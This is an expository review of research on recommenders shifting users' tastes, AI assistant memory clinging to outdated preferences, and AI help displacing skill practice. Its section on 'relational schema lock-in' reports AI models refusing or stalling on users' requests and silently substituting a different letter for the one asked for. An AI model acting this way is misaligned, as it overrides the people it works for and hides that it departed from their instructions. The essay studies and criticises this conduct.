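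In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to estimate how a recommender would influence people's preferences before anyone uses it. Their method starts with records of what earlier recommenders displayed and what people chose. A neural network learns to infer each person's current preferences from her history, and an assumed rule predicts her next choice from those preferences. To estimate where her preferences would end up under a new recommender, the researchers have it make a list, simulate her choice, add that choice to her history and repeat.

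They also needed a standard for which changes to worry about, and used two. One is the person's initial tastes. The other is how her tastes would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. This is meant to approximate how people would have changed without the recommender, but a random feed isn't neutral. Someone new to beer who got random bottles from a catalogue full of strong ales would be introduced to very different beers than she would at her local pub.

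Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximise it over the long run. The long-run system got more engagement (7.49 against 5.71) by moving users towards tastes that made them easier to predict. But its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' original tastes, against 1.99 for the short-run system. When the researchers added both standards to the training objective, the long-run system's score by original tastes rose to 6.21, and its engagement fell to 5.28. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is about 30%.

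The researchers built the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from shifting people's tastes. It therefore cannot show how often real recommenders do this. They also warn against relying on initial tastes alone, since that would reward a system for keeping people as they were.

More recent simulations support the narrower claim that recommenders can reduce variety. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) repeatedly retrained eight algorithms on the choices of simulated users, and confirmed that some reduced diversity and favoured popular items more over time. The users picked at random from a list of 30 recommendations, so the result came from algorithms learning from their own earlier lists, not from changing tastes. Re-ranking the lists to counteract this could have a lasting effect if configured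 well.

### Skipping, "Not Interested" and resets

The most direct recent evidence on whether a feed stops recommending videos about an old interest comes from TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts on the mobile app, each assigned cooking, fitness or sports betting as its topic. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 videos, then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching everything on the topic and skipping the rest.

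The researchers then copied the account's viewing history from the feed onto new accounts, so they could treat accounts with identical histories differently. For the next 200 videos, they skipped everything on the topic on some of the new accounts. On others, they watched those videos and marked them "Not Interested", an option users can reach only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

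In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it and 4.75% for those that used "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no recorded interest. In the main experiment, with five runs per topic, both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed over time, and "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs.

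In a final phase of 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the first kind of account received significantly more of the topic than the second:

| Topic | Share of feed with no interest shown | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
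| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Someone who has outgrown cooking videos won't start watching them again, so the relapses matter little to her. The main finding for her is that the feed adjusted within a few hundred videos. The relapses are more worrying for someone who is trying to stop watching betting videos and gives in one evening. A control that kept suppressing a rejected topic after such a lapse would help this person, but it would also respond slowly to someone who rejected cooking videos for a while and then took up cooking again. The system can't tell from what people watch whether they have lapsed or regained an interest.

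The accounts also had short histories. In the cooking test, roughly 10 to 30 rejections per account had to outweigh about 90 watched cooking videos, whereas a real user may have watched thousands. Real users are also less consistent and have other interests that could replace the old one. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a statistically clear reduction may still disappoint people. After 200 videos of steady skipping, someone could reasonably be annoyed that one video in six was still about cooking.

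Findings like these may not last long. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results reproduced poorly. In its tests, watching a video affected the feed most, whereas in an earlier audit, following an account did.

Other platforms may also be less responsive. In 2025 the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar, working with academics and child-safety groups, reported on Instagram's accounts for teenagers. The researchers found that the "not interested" control did not work effectively against inappropriate sexual or violent content, according to the Irish Examiner article *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. Fairplay (2025), a child-safety group, reported that 64% of the tools tested were ineffective. Meta replied that the report misrepresented how its tools work. These tests were about protecting children from harm, and a control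 that fails to remove violent videos might still remove videos about an outgrown interest such as gardening.

A reset should be the quickest way out of an old record. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) describes a button that clears a person's suggested content, after which the recommendations gradually become personal again, based on what she interacts with. She can also review the accounts she follows, which could otherwise bring old interests back. Fortune (2024) reported that the reset does not delete her data. No independent test of how well it works seems to have been published, and Kaplan and colleagues did not test TikTok's equivalent. A reset also clears all suggestions at once, so someone who is tired of one hobby has to give up a feed that otherwise suits her.

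People can also leave a platform. Twelve participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users give feedback to recommenders, had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations no longer matched their interests or became too repetitive. One described this as letting the system "cool down". These participants had noticed the mismatch, unlike the simulated people in the trust trap, who fell behind along with their assistants.

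### Listeners who were growing up

Children should be a hard case for any system that relies on past behaviour. In *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025) studied five years of real listening histories from 1,262 music listeners aged 12 to 25 in October 2011, to find out whether a simulation based on someone's early behaviour would still resemble that person years later.

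The first six months of data trained the recommender. The researchers used the next six to fit a model of how each listener chose. In this model, each time she listened to a genre adds to its pull on her, by an amount that shrinks with the time since then:

pull of a genre = Σ (hours since listening)^(−d)

The value of d determines how quickly past listening loses its influence. Something she heard 100 hours ago contributes 0.25 if d is 0.3, but only 0.025 if d is 0.8. The researchers tried six values in this range, and each worked best for at least a tenth of the listeners, so people seem to differ considerably in how much their older habits count.

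The simulation then ran for about four more years. Each week the recommender suggested ten artists, the simulated listener chose among them, and the recommender retrained on her choices. Ungruh and colleagues compared the genre mix of the artists she chose with that of the artists the real listener discovered in the same weeks, using a scale on which 1 means the mixes are identical.

For listeners who started at 13, the similarity was 0.68 after four weeks, 0.58 after a year and 0.50 by age 17. Alternative music rose from 21% to 22% of the simulated choices, while among the real listeners it fell from 17% to 13%. The number of new artists fell from about 14 in the first four weeks to 8 in the same period a year later for the real teenagers, but stayed at almost 19 for the simulated ones.

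The younger listeners moved further from their early tastes than the older ones, as the researchers had expected. More surprisingly, the simulation matched the adults no better than the children. Too little change in the simulated listeners' tastes doesn't fully explain the mismatch. With one of the two algorithms, they stayed closer to their early profiles than real listeners did. With the other, they moved further away on average but still did not end up where the real listeners had.

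The sample included only 23 listeners aged 12 and 42 aged 13. The simulation left out changes in what was popular and music that people discover without a recommender, such as through friends. The study shows that these listeners' tastes kept changing, whatever recommendations they were getting at the time. It cannot show that a recommender held anyone back, because no real listener received the simulation's recommendations.

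Its results also count against some of the evidence above. Carroll and colleagues' method would have to learn from people's histories how their tastes will develop under a new recommender. Ungruh and colleagues used a much simpler model of choice, but it had the advantage of being fitted to each listener individually, and its predictions still became less accurate within months.

### Changing taste and growing skill

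A recommender can allow for development if it models how people's tastes change with experience. McAuley and Leskovec's study of beer reviewers, described earlier, did this by training a separate recommender for each level of experience. A system could use those levels to offer a newcomer some beers that people come to like at the next level, as well as beers that suit other newcomers. She may not follow the same path as the others, though, and might be happy to stay with lager.

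However, their model measures taste rather than skill. It places a reviewer at an experience level because the recommender for that level predicts her ratings well. She could reach the highest level without being able to identify any hop variety, or by copying the scores of reviewers she admires. If she became a skilled taster but still preferred lager, the model might never detect her skill.

None of the studies discussed here measured skill, so none shows that recommenders suppress it. Rystrøm counted ratings, Kaplan and colleagues counted videos, and Ungruh and colleagues compared genres. The evidence that recommenders narrow exposure is better, but much of it comes from simulations. Narrower exposure could plausibly slow learning. A guitarist whose feed contains only three-chord songs may not come across anything harder. But the feed neither replaces her practice nor limits how much she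 can do. Researchers could test whether it matters by randomly assigning learners to feeds that stay at their old level or move ahead of it, then comparing how well they play some months later.

### Habits and aspirations

A feed can match someone's behaviour perfectly and still be unhelpful if she wants to behave differently. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued in *Behaviorism is Not Enough* that recommenders rely too heavily on what people do and should give more weight to what they say they want. Someone who watches gossip videos every night but wishes she were learning Spanish leaves a clear record of the gossip, so a system will show her less Spanish as it gets better at predicting her clicks.

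Knijnenburg and colleagues (2016), in *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization*, proposed that recommenders should help people develop and understand their own tastes. They suggested, among other things, showing lists of items that the system predicts a person will hate, or whose appeal it can't predict. These lists would let people discover that the system was wrong about them, which is difficult if it shows only its safest predictions.

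But what people say is unreliable too. Stating an aspiration takes no effort, and people may name the interests they think they ought to have. Rakova and Chowdhury also cite several studies which found that people rate the same item differently at different times. Suppose someone asks for Spanish lessons in January and is skipping all of them by March. She may have given in to habit, the lessons may be too easy, or she may have decided that she doesn't want to learn Spanish. If the system keeps recommending the lessons, it treats what she wanted in January as fixed, just as a system that learned from her clicks would have treated her taste for gossip as fixed.

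*Compass* (2026) describes a tool that acts on stated preferences. Users describe what they want to see more of or avoid, and can add example videos. The tool compares upcoming videos with these descriptions and regularly checks how much of the feed matches. If too little matches, it sends the platform simulated signs of engagement, so that the recommender receives a record closer to the user's aspirations than to her habits. If that doesn't work, it inserts suitable videos directly into the feed, and it removes those she wants to avoid. This could help the would-be Spanish speaker a lot while she still wants to learn. If she changes her mind, however, a low match will still trigger the same correction unless she edits her description.

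## Assistants that put the remembered user above the present request

When someone's tastes change, she mostly has to show the recommender through what she watches and skips. The analyst can tell an AI assistant in words that she wants to learn to write her own queries, which should make an outdated record much easier to overcome. But the assistant still has a year of evidence that she wants finished queries, and it may give that evidence more weight than her new request.

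### How an old note reaches a new answer

An assistant remembers a user through software that adds text about her to her message before the language model reads it. The model itself doesn't change when she tells it something. The added text may be a stored fact (such as "works with sales data"), a summary of many conversations, or passages found by searching old chats. ChatGPT uses all of these. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar combination, in which Claude saves notes by topic during a chat and, on paid plans, can also search earlier chats.

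Each kind of text can remain in use after it stops being true. A stored fact stays the same until it is edited. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tend to become outdated. In one of its examples, a user who is back from Singapore asks for take-out and gets a list of 24-hour restaurants in Singapore. A summary may keep a conclusion but lose the circumstances behind it, such as the Friday deadline that made the analyst want her queries quickly. A search finds passages that resemble the new request, whether or not they are still true.

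At both OpenAI and Anthropic, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the memories made from it. The analyst could delete the chat in which she typed "just give me the query", and the note might still be in the assistant's memory.

These systems are improving. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own tests, in which ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, and its long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

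### Changes that users announce

In *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions about long chat histories, including some about facts the user later updated. In August 2024 they tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT with memory switched on, using short histories. It answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when the same model could read the whole history. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on.

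Memory systems have since become much better at the questions about updated facts. *MemReader* (2026) lists scores between 53% and 90% for four existing systems, and *Eywa* (2026) reports 96% for its own, although the test conditions differed. (A successor, described by Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LongMemEval-V2*, tests what agents learn about websites instead of what they know about a user.)

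Using an updated preference is harder than recalling it. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, a benchmark in which simulated users change their preferences over as many as 60 sessions. The model has to pick the most suitable of four replies, and some of the wrong ones rely on outdated information. Fifteen models averaged 72% on questions about why a preference had changed, but only 43% on recognising the latest preference. *RGMem* (2025) later used a memory system to raise a model's overall score from 52% by more than 22 percentage points.

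In the third version of the benchmark, Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had both the highest and lowest scores on questions asked after a preference had changed or expired. It scored 80% with a text summary that it kept up to date, and 57% with a commercial product that retrieves stored notes. Reading the entire history gave 73%, so the summary was more useful than the full history.

### Changes that users only imply

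People often don't announce that their circumstances have changed. In one example from the benchmark *STALE*, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't contradict the first, but an assistant that then recommends a cycling route has missed the obvious implication that the user can't cycle for now. The benchmark has 400 such cases, each tested with three kinds of prompt. For this case, they might be a question about whether the user still cycles to work, a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day", and a request for a commuting plan that mentions neither the cycling nor the injury.

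The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When the old and new remarks concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lived, it recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly and took it into account when planning in 71%. It challenged only 30% of requests that assumed the old fact was still true.

When a request assumed the old fact, a memory system called LightMem retrieved the new evidence 78% of the time, but 99% of its answers in those cases were still wrong. One cause was that it rarely marked old notes as needing an update when new evidence arrived. A prototype that checked which old notes were still valid when new evidence arrived raised a small model's score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

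*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests models on preferences that change after a life event. One simulated user enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks, without restating her preference. The model reads about six months of conversation and picks one of five replies. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old one. The best of 25 models chose correctly 52.8% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly.

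The bias towards past preferences was consistent but small. On average, the models scored 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Overall scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

In a smaller test, the researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. The models scored 27% and 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. The models often failed to infer what had changed, even from the relevant conversations alone.

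But an assistant may not always be right to make this inference. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences that a planned new experience might affect. Large changes in several of these preferences followed only 17.5% of the experiences. An assistant that assumed such a change every time would usually be wrong. It could ask the user instead, but a multiple-choice test gives no credit for asking.

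Retrieval accounts for more of the failures in other results. *DynamicMem* (2026) simulates 15 months of a person's activity across 16 apps and traces over 93% of failures to what the memory system retrieved rather than to the model that answered. The results probably differ because app records contain direct evidence of a new habit, whereas a conversation about a new job may never mention the preference that the job changed.

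### Why a model may use the old value

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied what happens inside a model that has read both an old and a new value. They repeatedly updated one variable, such as a meal preference, and asked the model for the current value. In one test, 331 of the 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, were earlier values of the right variable.

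The new value was still present in the model. In a related test on dialogues about preferences, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal activity. When the model answered with an old preference, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 85%. The errors came from the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the text contributes to the answer. Several old values together could receive more attention than the single current one. Redirecting attention to the current value corrected most of these errors without retraining.

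Moving a repeated mention of an old preference closer to the question also raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 15% to 37%, even though the mention was labelled as historical. Memory software could cause the same problem by placing an old note next to a new request. However, GPT-4o made no such errors in this test, and the newer models failed mainly on much harder material. After reading logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol identified the current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. One outdated note about finished queries should be far easier to handle than those logs.

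### When the old preference is still valid

The analyst may want finished queries on Fridays and explanations on other days. Her old preference would then still be valid, but the assistant should apply it only some of the time. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by changing the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same. The possible replies include one that sets the preference aside and says so, and one that does so silently. This separates what an assistant does about a preference from whether it mentions it.

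*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) scores the use of a new preference separately from contamination by the old one, so a generic answer avoids contamination but still fails for not using the new preference. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) also penalises answers that rely on invalidated memories, and finds that models often give them. Jiang and colleagues also test whether assistants use accurate information that nobody needs. In one of their examples, a user asks about buying a car and the assistant lectures them about preparing for an upcoming presentation.

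### Relational schema lock-in

In all these tests, the assistant has to work out what the user wants now. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) instead studies cases in which the user has just said what she wants, but the assistant resists because of what it knows about her.

Yang uses the term "relational schema" for an assistant's accumulated understanding of a particular user and how to help them. Relational schema lock-in occurs when the assistant lets this understanding override the user's current instruction without the user's authorisation. Unlike lock-in as used so far, it can occur in a single reply that has no lasting effect on the user, and even when the assistant's understanding is up to date.

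Yang contrasts lock-in, in which an assistant gives too much weight to who the user has been, with sycophancy, in which it gives too much weight to what the user is saying now, for example by agreeing with a false claim. Fixing one could therefore worsen the other. Training an assistant to hold its position when a user pushes back might reduce sycophancy, but also make it more likely to resist a genuine change of mind.

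Yang's first study collected 118 public reports of relevant behaviour by AI systems. In one, a user asked for one last image prompt. The assistant listed the user's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to help further. Another assistant refused an unrelated technical request because the user had earlier mentioned sleeping badly. Yang selected the reports from thousands of search results, so they show that people encounter such behaviour but not how often.

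### Six models and a reversed instruction

The second study tested whether a conversation's history could cause this resistance. Six models each talked for ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. In one version of the history, the executive remained sure that the removal was right. In another, the executive wavered but kept returning to that view, and in a third, the executive came to see the removal as a mistake. The executive then reversed course without explanation. After the first two histories, the executive asked for an email offering Alex full reinstatement. After the third, the executive asked for an announcement that the company would hire someone else. Each model went through each history 15 times, for a total of 270 runs.

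In a second scenario, run 90 times, a founder spent ten turns discussing how to take a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board.

| Model | Delivered the message about Alex | Delivered messages with unrequested changes | Email to the board: faithful / different decision / withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
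| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

Without any history, the five models that Yang could still test delivered the message about Alex in all 130 runs, so the history clearly made a difference. Claude resisted reinstating Alex after a history against it, and resisted ruling out a return after a history in favour of one. Kimi and GLM mainly resisted reinstatement, so they may also have had a leaning of their own on the decision.

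Most changes to delivered messages left the decision intact. DeepSeek, for example, usually added an apology or conciliatory language. In the board scenario, though, only 9 of the 90 replies carried out the founder's decision. Another 36 were emails announcing something else, such as a pause before going public later, and in the other 45 the model withheld the email. This scenario had no comparison without history, so its evidence about the cause is weaker.

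After the request about Alex, the executive asked whether there was anything else to consider. In 268 of 270 runs, the model gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 did so in all 45 of its runs, after writing every message it was asked for. The models therefore differed much more in whether they acted on an objection without being asked than in whether they could produce one.

But the comparison without history removes every fact about Alex as well as the model's picture of the user. A model that has just read ten rounds of reasons against reinstatement has grounds to object, whoever gave the reasons. A better comparison would supply the same facts in a neutral briefing. Yang does have some evidence that the models were responding to the user. In 46 of the 49 replies that stalled without openly refusing, the model referred to things about this user, mostly the executive's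 earlier statements. But a careful human colleague might also quote the boss's words back after an unexplained reversal.

The stalling may also have been brief. Stalling accounted for 38 of Claude's 41 failures to deliver, and in stalling replies the assistant often promised the message once the executive explained or reconsidered. One more sentence from the executive might have been enough to get it, but the main result counts only the first reply, and Yang did not test what happens when users explain their change of mind.

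### What people did with the letters

The third study tested how such replies affect people. In a simulated investment, 360 participants put $10,000 into a startup, ranked their reasons for supporting it and wrote a letter promoting it with an AI assistant. Later in the simulation, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. The participants then chose to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang wrote all the assistant's replies in advance and randomly assigned each participant one of six responses.

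| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing | Final intent was to suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter immediately | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the participant's main reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Reopened the decision without citing specific history | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
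| Openly resisted, citing the history | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without pointing out the change | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

The substituted letter kept the investment pending instead of cancelling it. Of the 45 people who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. Participants rated the assistant that made the switch as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that obeyed. They noticed more easily when an assistant openly resisted, and everyone who then sent a letter sent the one they had asked for.

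This is experimental evidence that an assistant's departure from an instruction can change what people do, but it is weaker evidence about memory, because citing the participant's own reason had no detectable advantage or disadvantage over reopening the decision in general terms. In four of the conditions, participants had to take an extra step before they got a letter, and that inconvenience alone may have put some of them off. They also could not edit the letter themselves, which they could have done in an ordinary email program.

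Both experiments also placed the history within one continuous interaction. A short note saved months ago might influence an assistant less than ten rounds of recent argument, or it might have more influence if the software presents it as an established fact. Yang thinks the findings could plausibly extend to memory across sessions but have not been tested there.

### When a reminder helps

An assistant that recalls someone's earlier reasons for a decision may help them, because people forget those reasons and a bad week can make a good plan look hopeless. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that a detailed user model could help a student notice that she has been drifting from her stated goals for weeks. They cite a review of 138 randomised studies in which encouraging people to monitor their progress made them more likely to reach their goals.

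Yang's own figures give this view some support, because some people who got what they asked for no longer agreed with it a few minutes later. Of the 60 participants whose assistant obeyed immediately, 53 sent the cancellation letter, but 26 said at the end that they intended to suspend the investment. So at least 19 had sent a letter that no longer matched their intention, compared with at most 18 of the 60 who received the substituted letter. This hardly justifies the substitution, since the substituted letter may itself have changed people's minds, and it took the decision away from them.

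A reminder can provide this benefit without overriding anyone. Yang recommends that an assistant follow any permissible current instruction, use the history to check whether a change is intended, and point out any important departure from that history separately from the document it has written. But asking permission to comment reduced the number of letters sent about as much as open resistance did, so Yang would reserve checking for decisions with high enough stakes. Asking the analyst whether she really wants an explanation would rarely be worth it.

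### The analyst changes course

If the analyst writes "from now on, explain the query and let me write it", the assistant will probably comply, because she has stated the change. If she only mentions an evening course on databases and later asks for Friday's figures, the assistant may not connect the course with the request. Even if it does, she might still want the finished query that day. She could switch memory off for a chat, which Claude allows only before the first message, but she might then have to describe the company's database again.

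A reply that looks like a lesson but contains the complete query would be the equivalent of a substituted letter. She would notice it sooner than Yang's participants did, but by then she would already have seen the answer.

Her new goal could cause the same conflict in reverse. Some months later, the assistant's memory might include a note that she is learning SQL. Late one Friday she asks for a finished query, and the assistant gives her a hint instead because she once said she wanted to learn. The note is accurate and the assistant is trying to help her learn, but this would still be relational schema lock-in unless she had asked for such refusals in advance, as a programmer in one of Yang's reports had.

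Yang's experiments were about decisions rather than skills. A participant could change her mind about an investment in a moment, but the analyst will still need time to learn SQL after she says she wants to.

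## When help replaces the practice that builds skill

The analyst's first attempts at writing a query will mostly fail. She may misspell the name of a table and get an error message, or combine two tables wrongly and find twice as many customers as the company has. She learns how the database fits together by working out what went wrong each time and trying again. If an assistant writes the query for her, her assisted performance improves immediately, but she has no errors of her own to learn from.

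She might still learn from the finished queries, and she would get through more of them. Suppose in an hour she could either write three queries herself or read twelve that the assistant wrote. Reading would teach her more if she learned more than a quarter as much from reading a query as from writing one. If she pasted the assistant's queries into the database unread, she would learn almost nothing, however many she used. Researchers can measure how help affects learning by having some people practise with help and others without it, then testing everyone without help.

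People who practised with help may score lower on such a test than people who practised alone even though both groups improved, so a lower score doesn't have to mean that someone has lost a skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a method for testing what people retain after using AI to check facts, and warns against treating this kind of shortfall as a decline from what a person could do before. The experiments with AI assistants mostly measure the shortfall between groups, rather than a decline in anyone's skill.

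### Answers and hints in a mathematics class

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran such a test with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students worked on practice problems and took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

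The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their textbook and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", a chat program much like ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but with extra instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students often make.

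On a scale from 0 to 1, students with only their books averaged 0.28 during practice. GPT Base raised this by 0.14, or 48%, and GPT Tutor by 0.36, or 127%. In the exam, the book group averaged 0.32, and the GPT Base group scored 0.054 lower, a loss of 17%. The GPT Tutor group scored almost the same as the book group. The 17% is a rough estimate, since the standard error Bastani and colleagues report is compatible with a loss of about 3% to 30%.

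Practice scores with either program were a poor guide to learning. GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice scores, but they did no better in the exam than students who had practised with a textbook. The students did not notice this. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

The loss does not seem to have come from students learning GPT Base's mistakes, even though it was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to a problem. Bastani and colleagues compared problems and found that where GPT Base often reasoned wrongly, its users did much worse in practice but hardly any worse on the matching exam problem. They conclude that students had mainly used the program as a "crutch".

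That conclusion is plausible but less secure than the exam result. For a problem that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss was 0.035, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Also, unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, and the trial can't separate the benefits of the two.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people recruited online. To avoid wrong answers, the researchers gave the assistant, GPT-5, the solution to every problem in advance. People in the AI group could get an answer by typing "answer?" into a sidebar. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and they had three more problems to do alone. A control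 group worked on the same problems without AI throughout. Participants in both groups could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on being right.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved the final problems (AI group / control) | Skipped them (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
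| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The original fractions experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the difference. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, to leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all. But people in the AI group could pass this test by asking the assistant. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weakest members.

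In the corrected version, everyone first took a short pretest without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to the pretest, and removed it at the same point. Exclusion rates were then similar, at about 12% and 13%. The gap in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

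The remaining gap may not be a gap in skill. In all three experiments, the extra skipping was about half as large as the fall in correct answers, so some of the people who failed may not have tried. In the reading experiment, adults are unlikely to have become much better readers over five practice questions, so the control group probably gained little skill that the AI group missed. It seems more likely that people who had just lost their assistant put in less effort.

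Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using an assistant. Once they are used to getting answers in seconds, ordinary work may feel unusually slow and tiring. They may also have worked alone too little to know what they can manage. Either effect could grow over time, because someone who gives up sooner will turn to the assistant more often and practise less. But the researchers tested people immediately after taking the assistant away, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. It could also have been a brief reaction to losing a convenient tool.

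The loss was concentrated among people who used the assistant to get answers. In the corrected fractions experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly done this solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89%.

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. Those who ignored the assistant practised in much the same way as the control group, yet scored 12 points higher. Unless this was chance, they must already have been more able or more determined, although the groups had not differed significantly on the three easy pretest problems. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less interested from the start. The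 same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone.

### Learning from errors

The clearest evidence that help can replace practice comes from a study of programmers, because they were learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 regular Python users who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

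The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. All 26 finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The group without AI therefore learned more despite completing less work. Less effort on the quiz could explain some of the gap, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but here the participants had just had something to learn.

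The details also fit the idea that people learn by correcting errors. Participants without AI ran into more errors while working, and their lead was largest on quiz questions about finding faults in code. It was smallest on questions about reading code, which both groups had done. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted 24 people by how they had used the assistant:

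| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
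| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports overall average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. Half of the people in the table thus did about as well as those without an assistant, and the other half did far worse. The people who scored lowest used the assistant heavily and still took the longest. They scored poorly because they had it handle the errors they might have learned from.

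These groups are tiny, and good programmers may already be more likely to ask about concepts. Still, the table suggests that how much help someone uses is a poor measure of how much practice they lose. The analyst could paste in a finished query and still learn something by asking why it combines those two tables.

Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to learn Trio. Someone who wanted to learn it might have used the assistant more carefully, but might also have found that difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning.

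### Evidence from ordinary use

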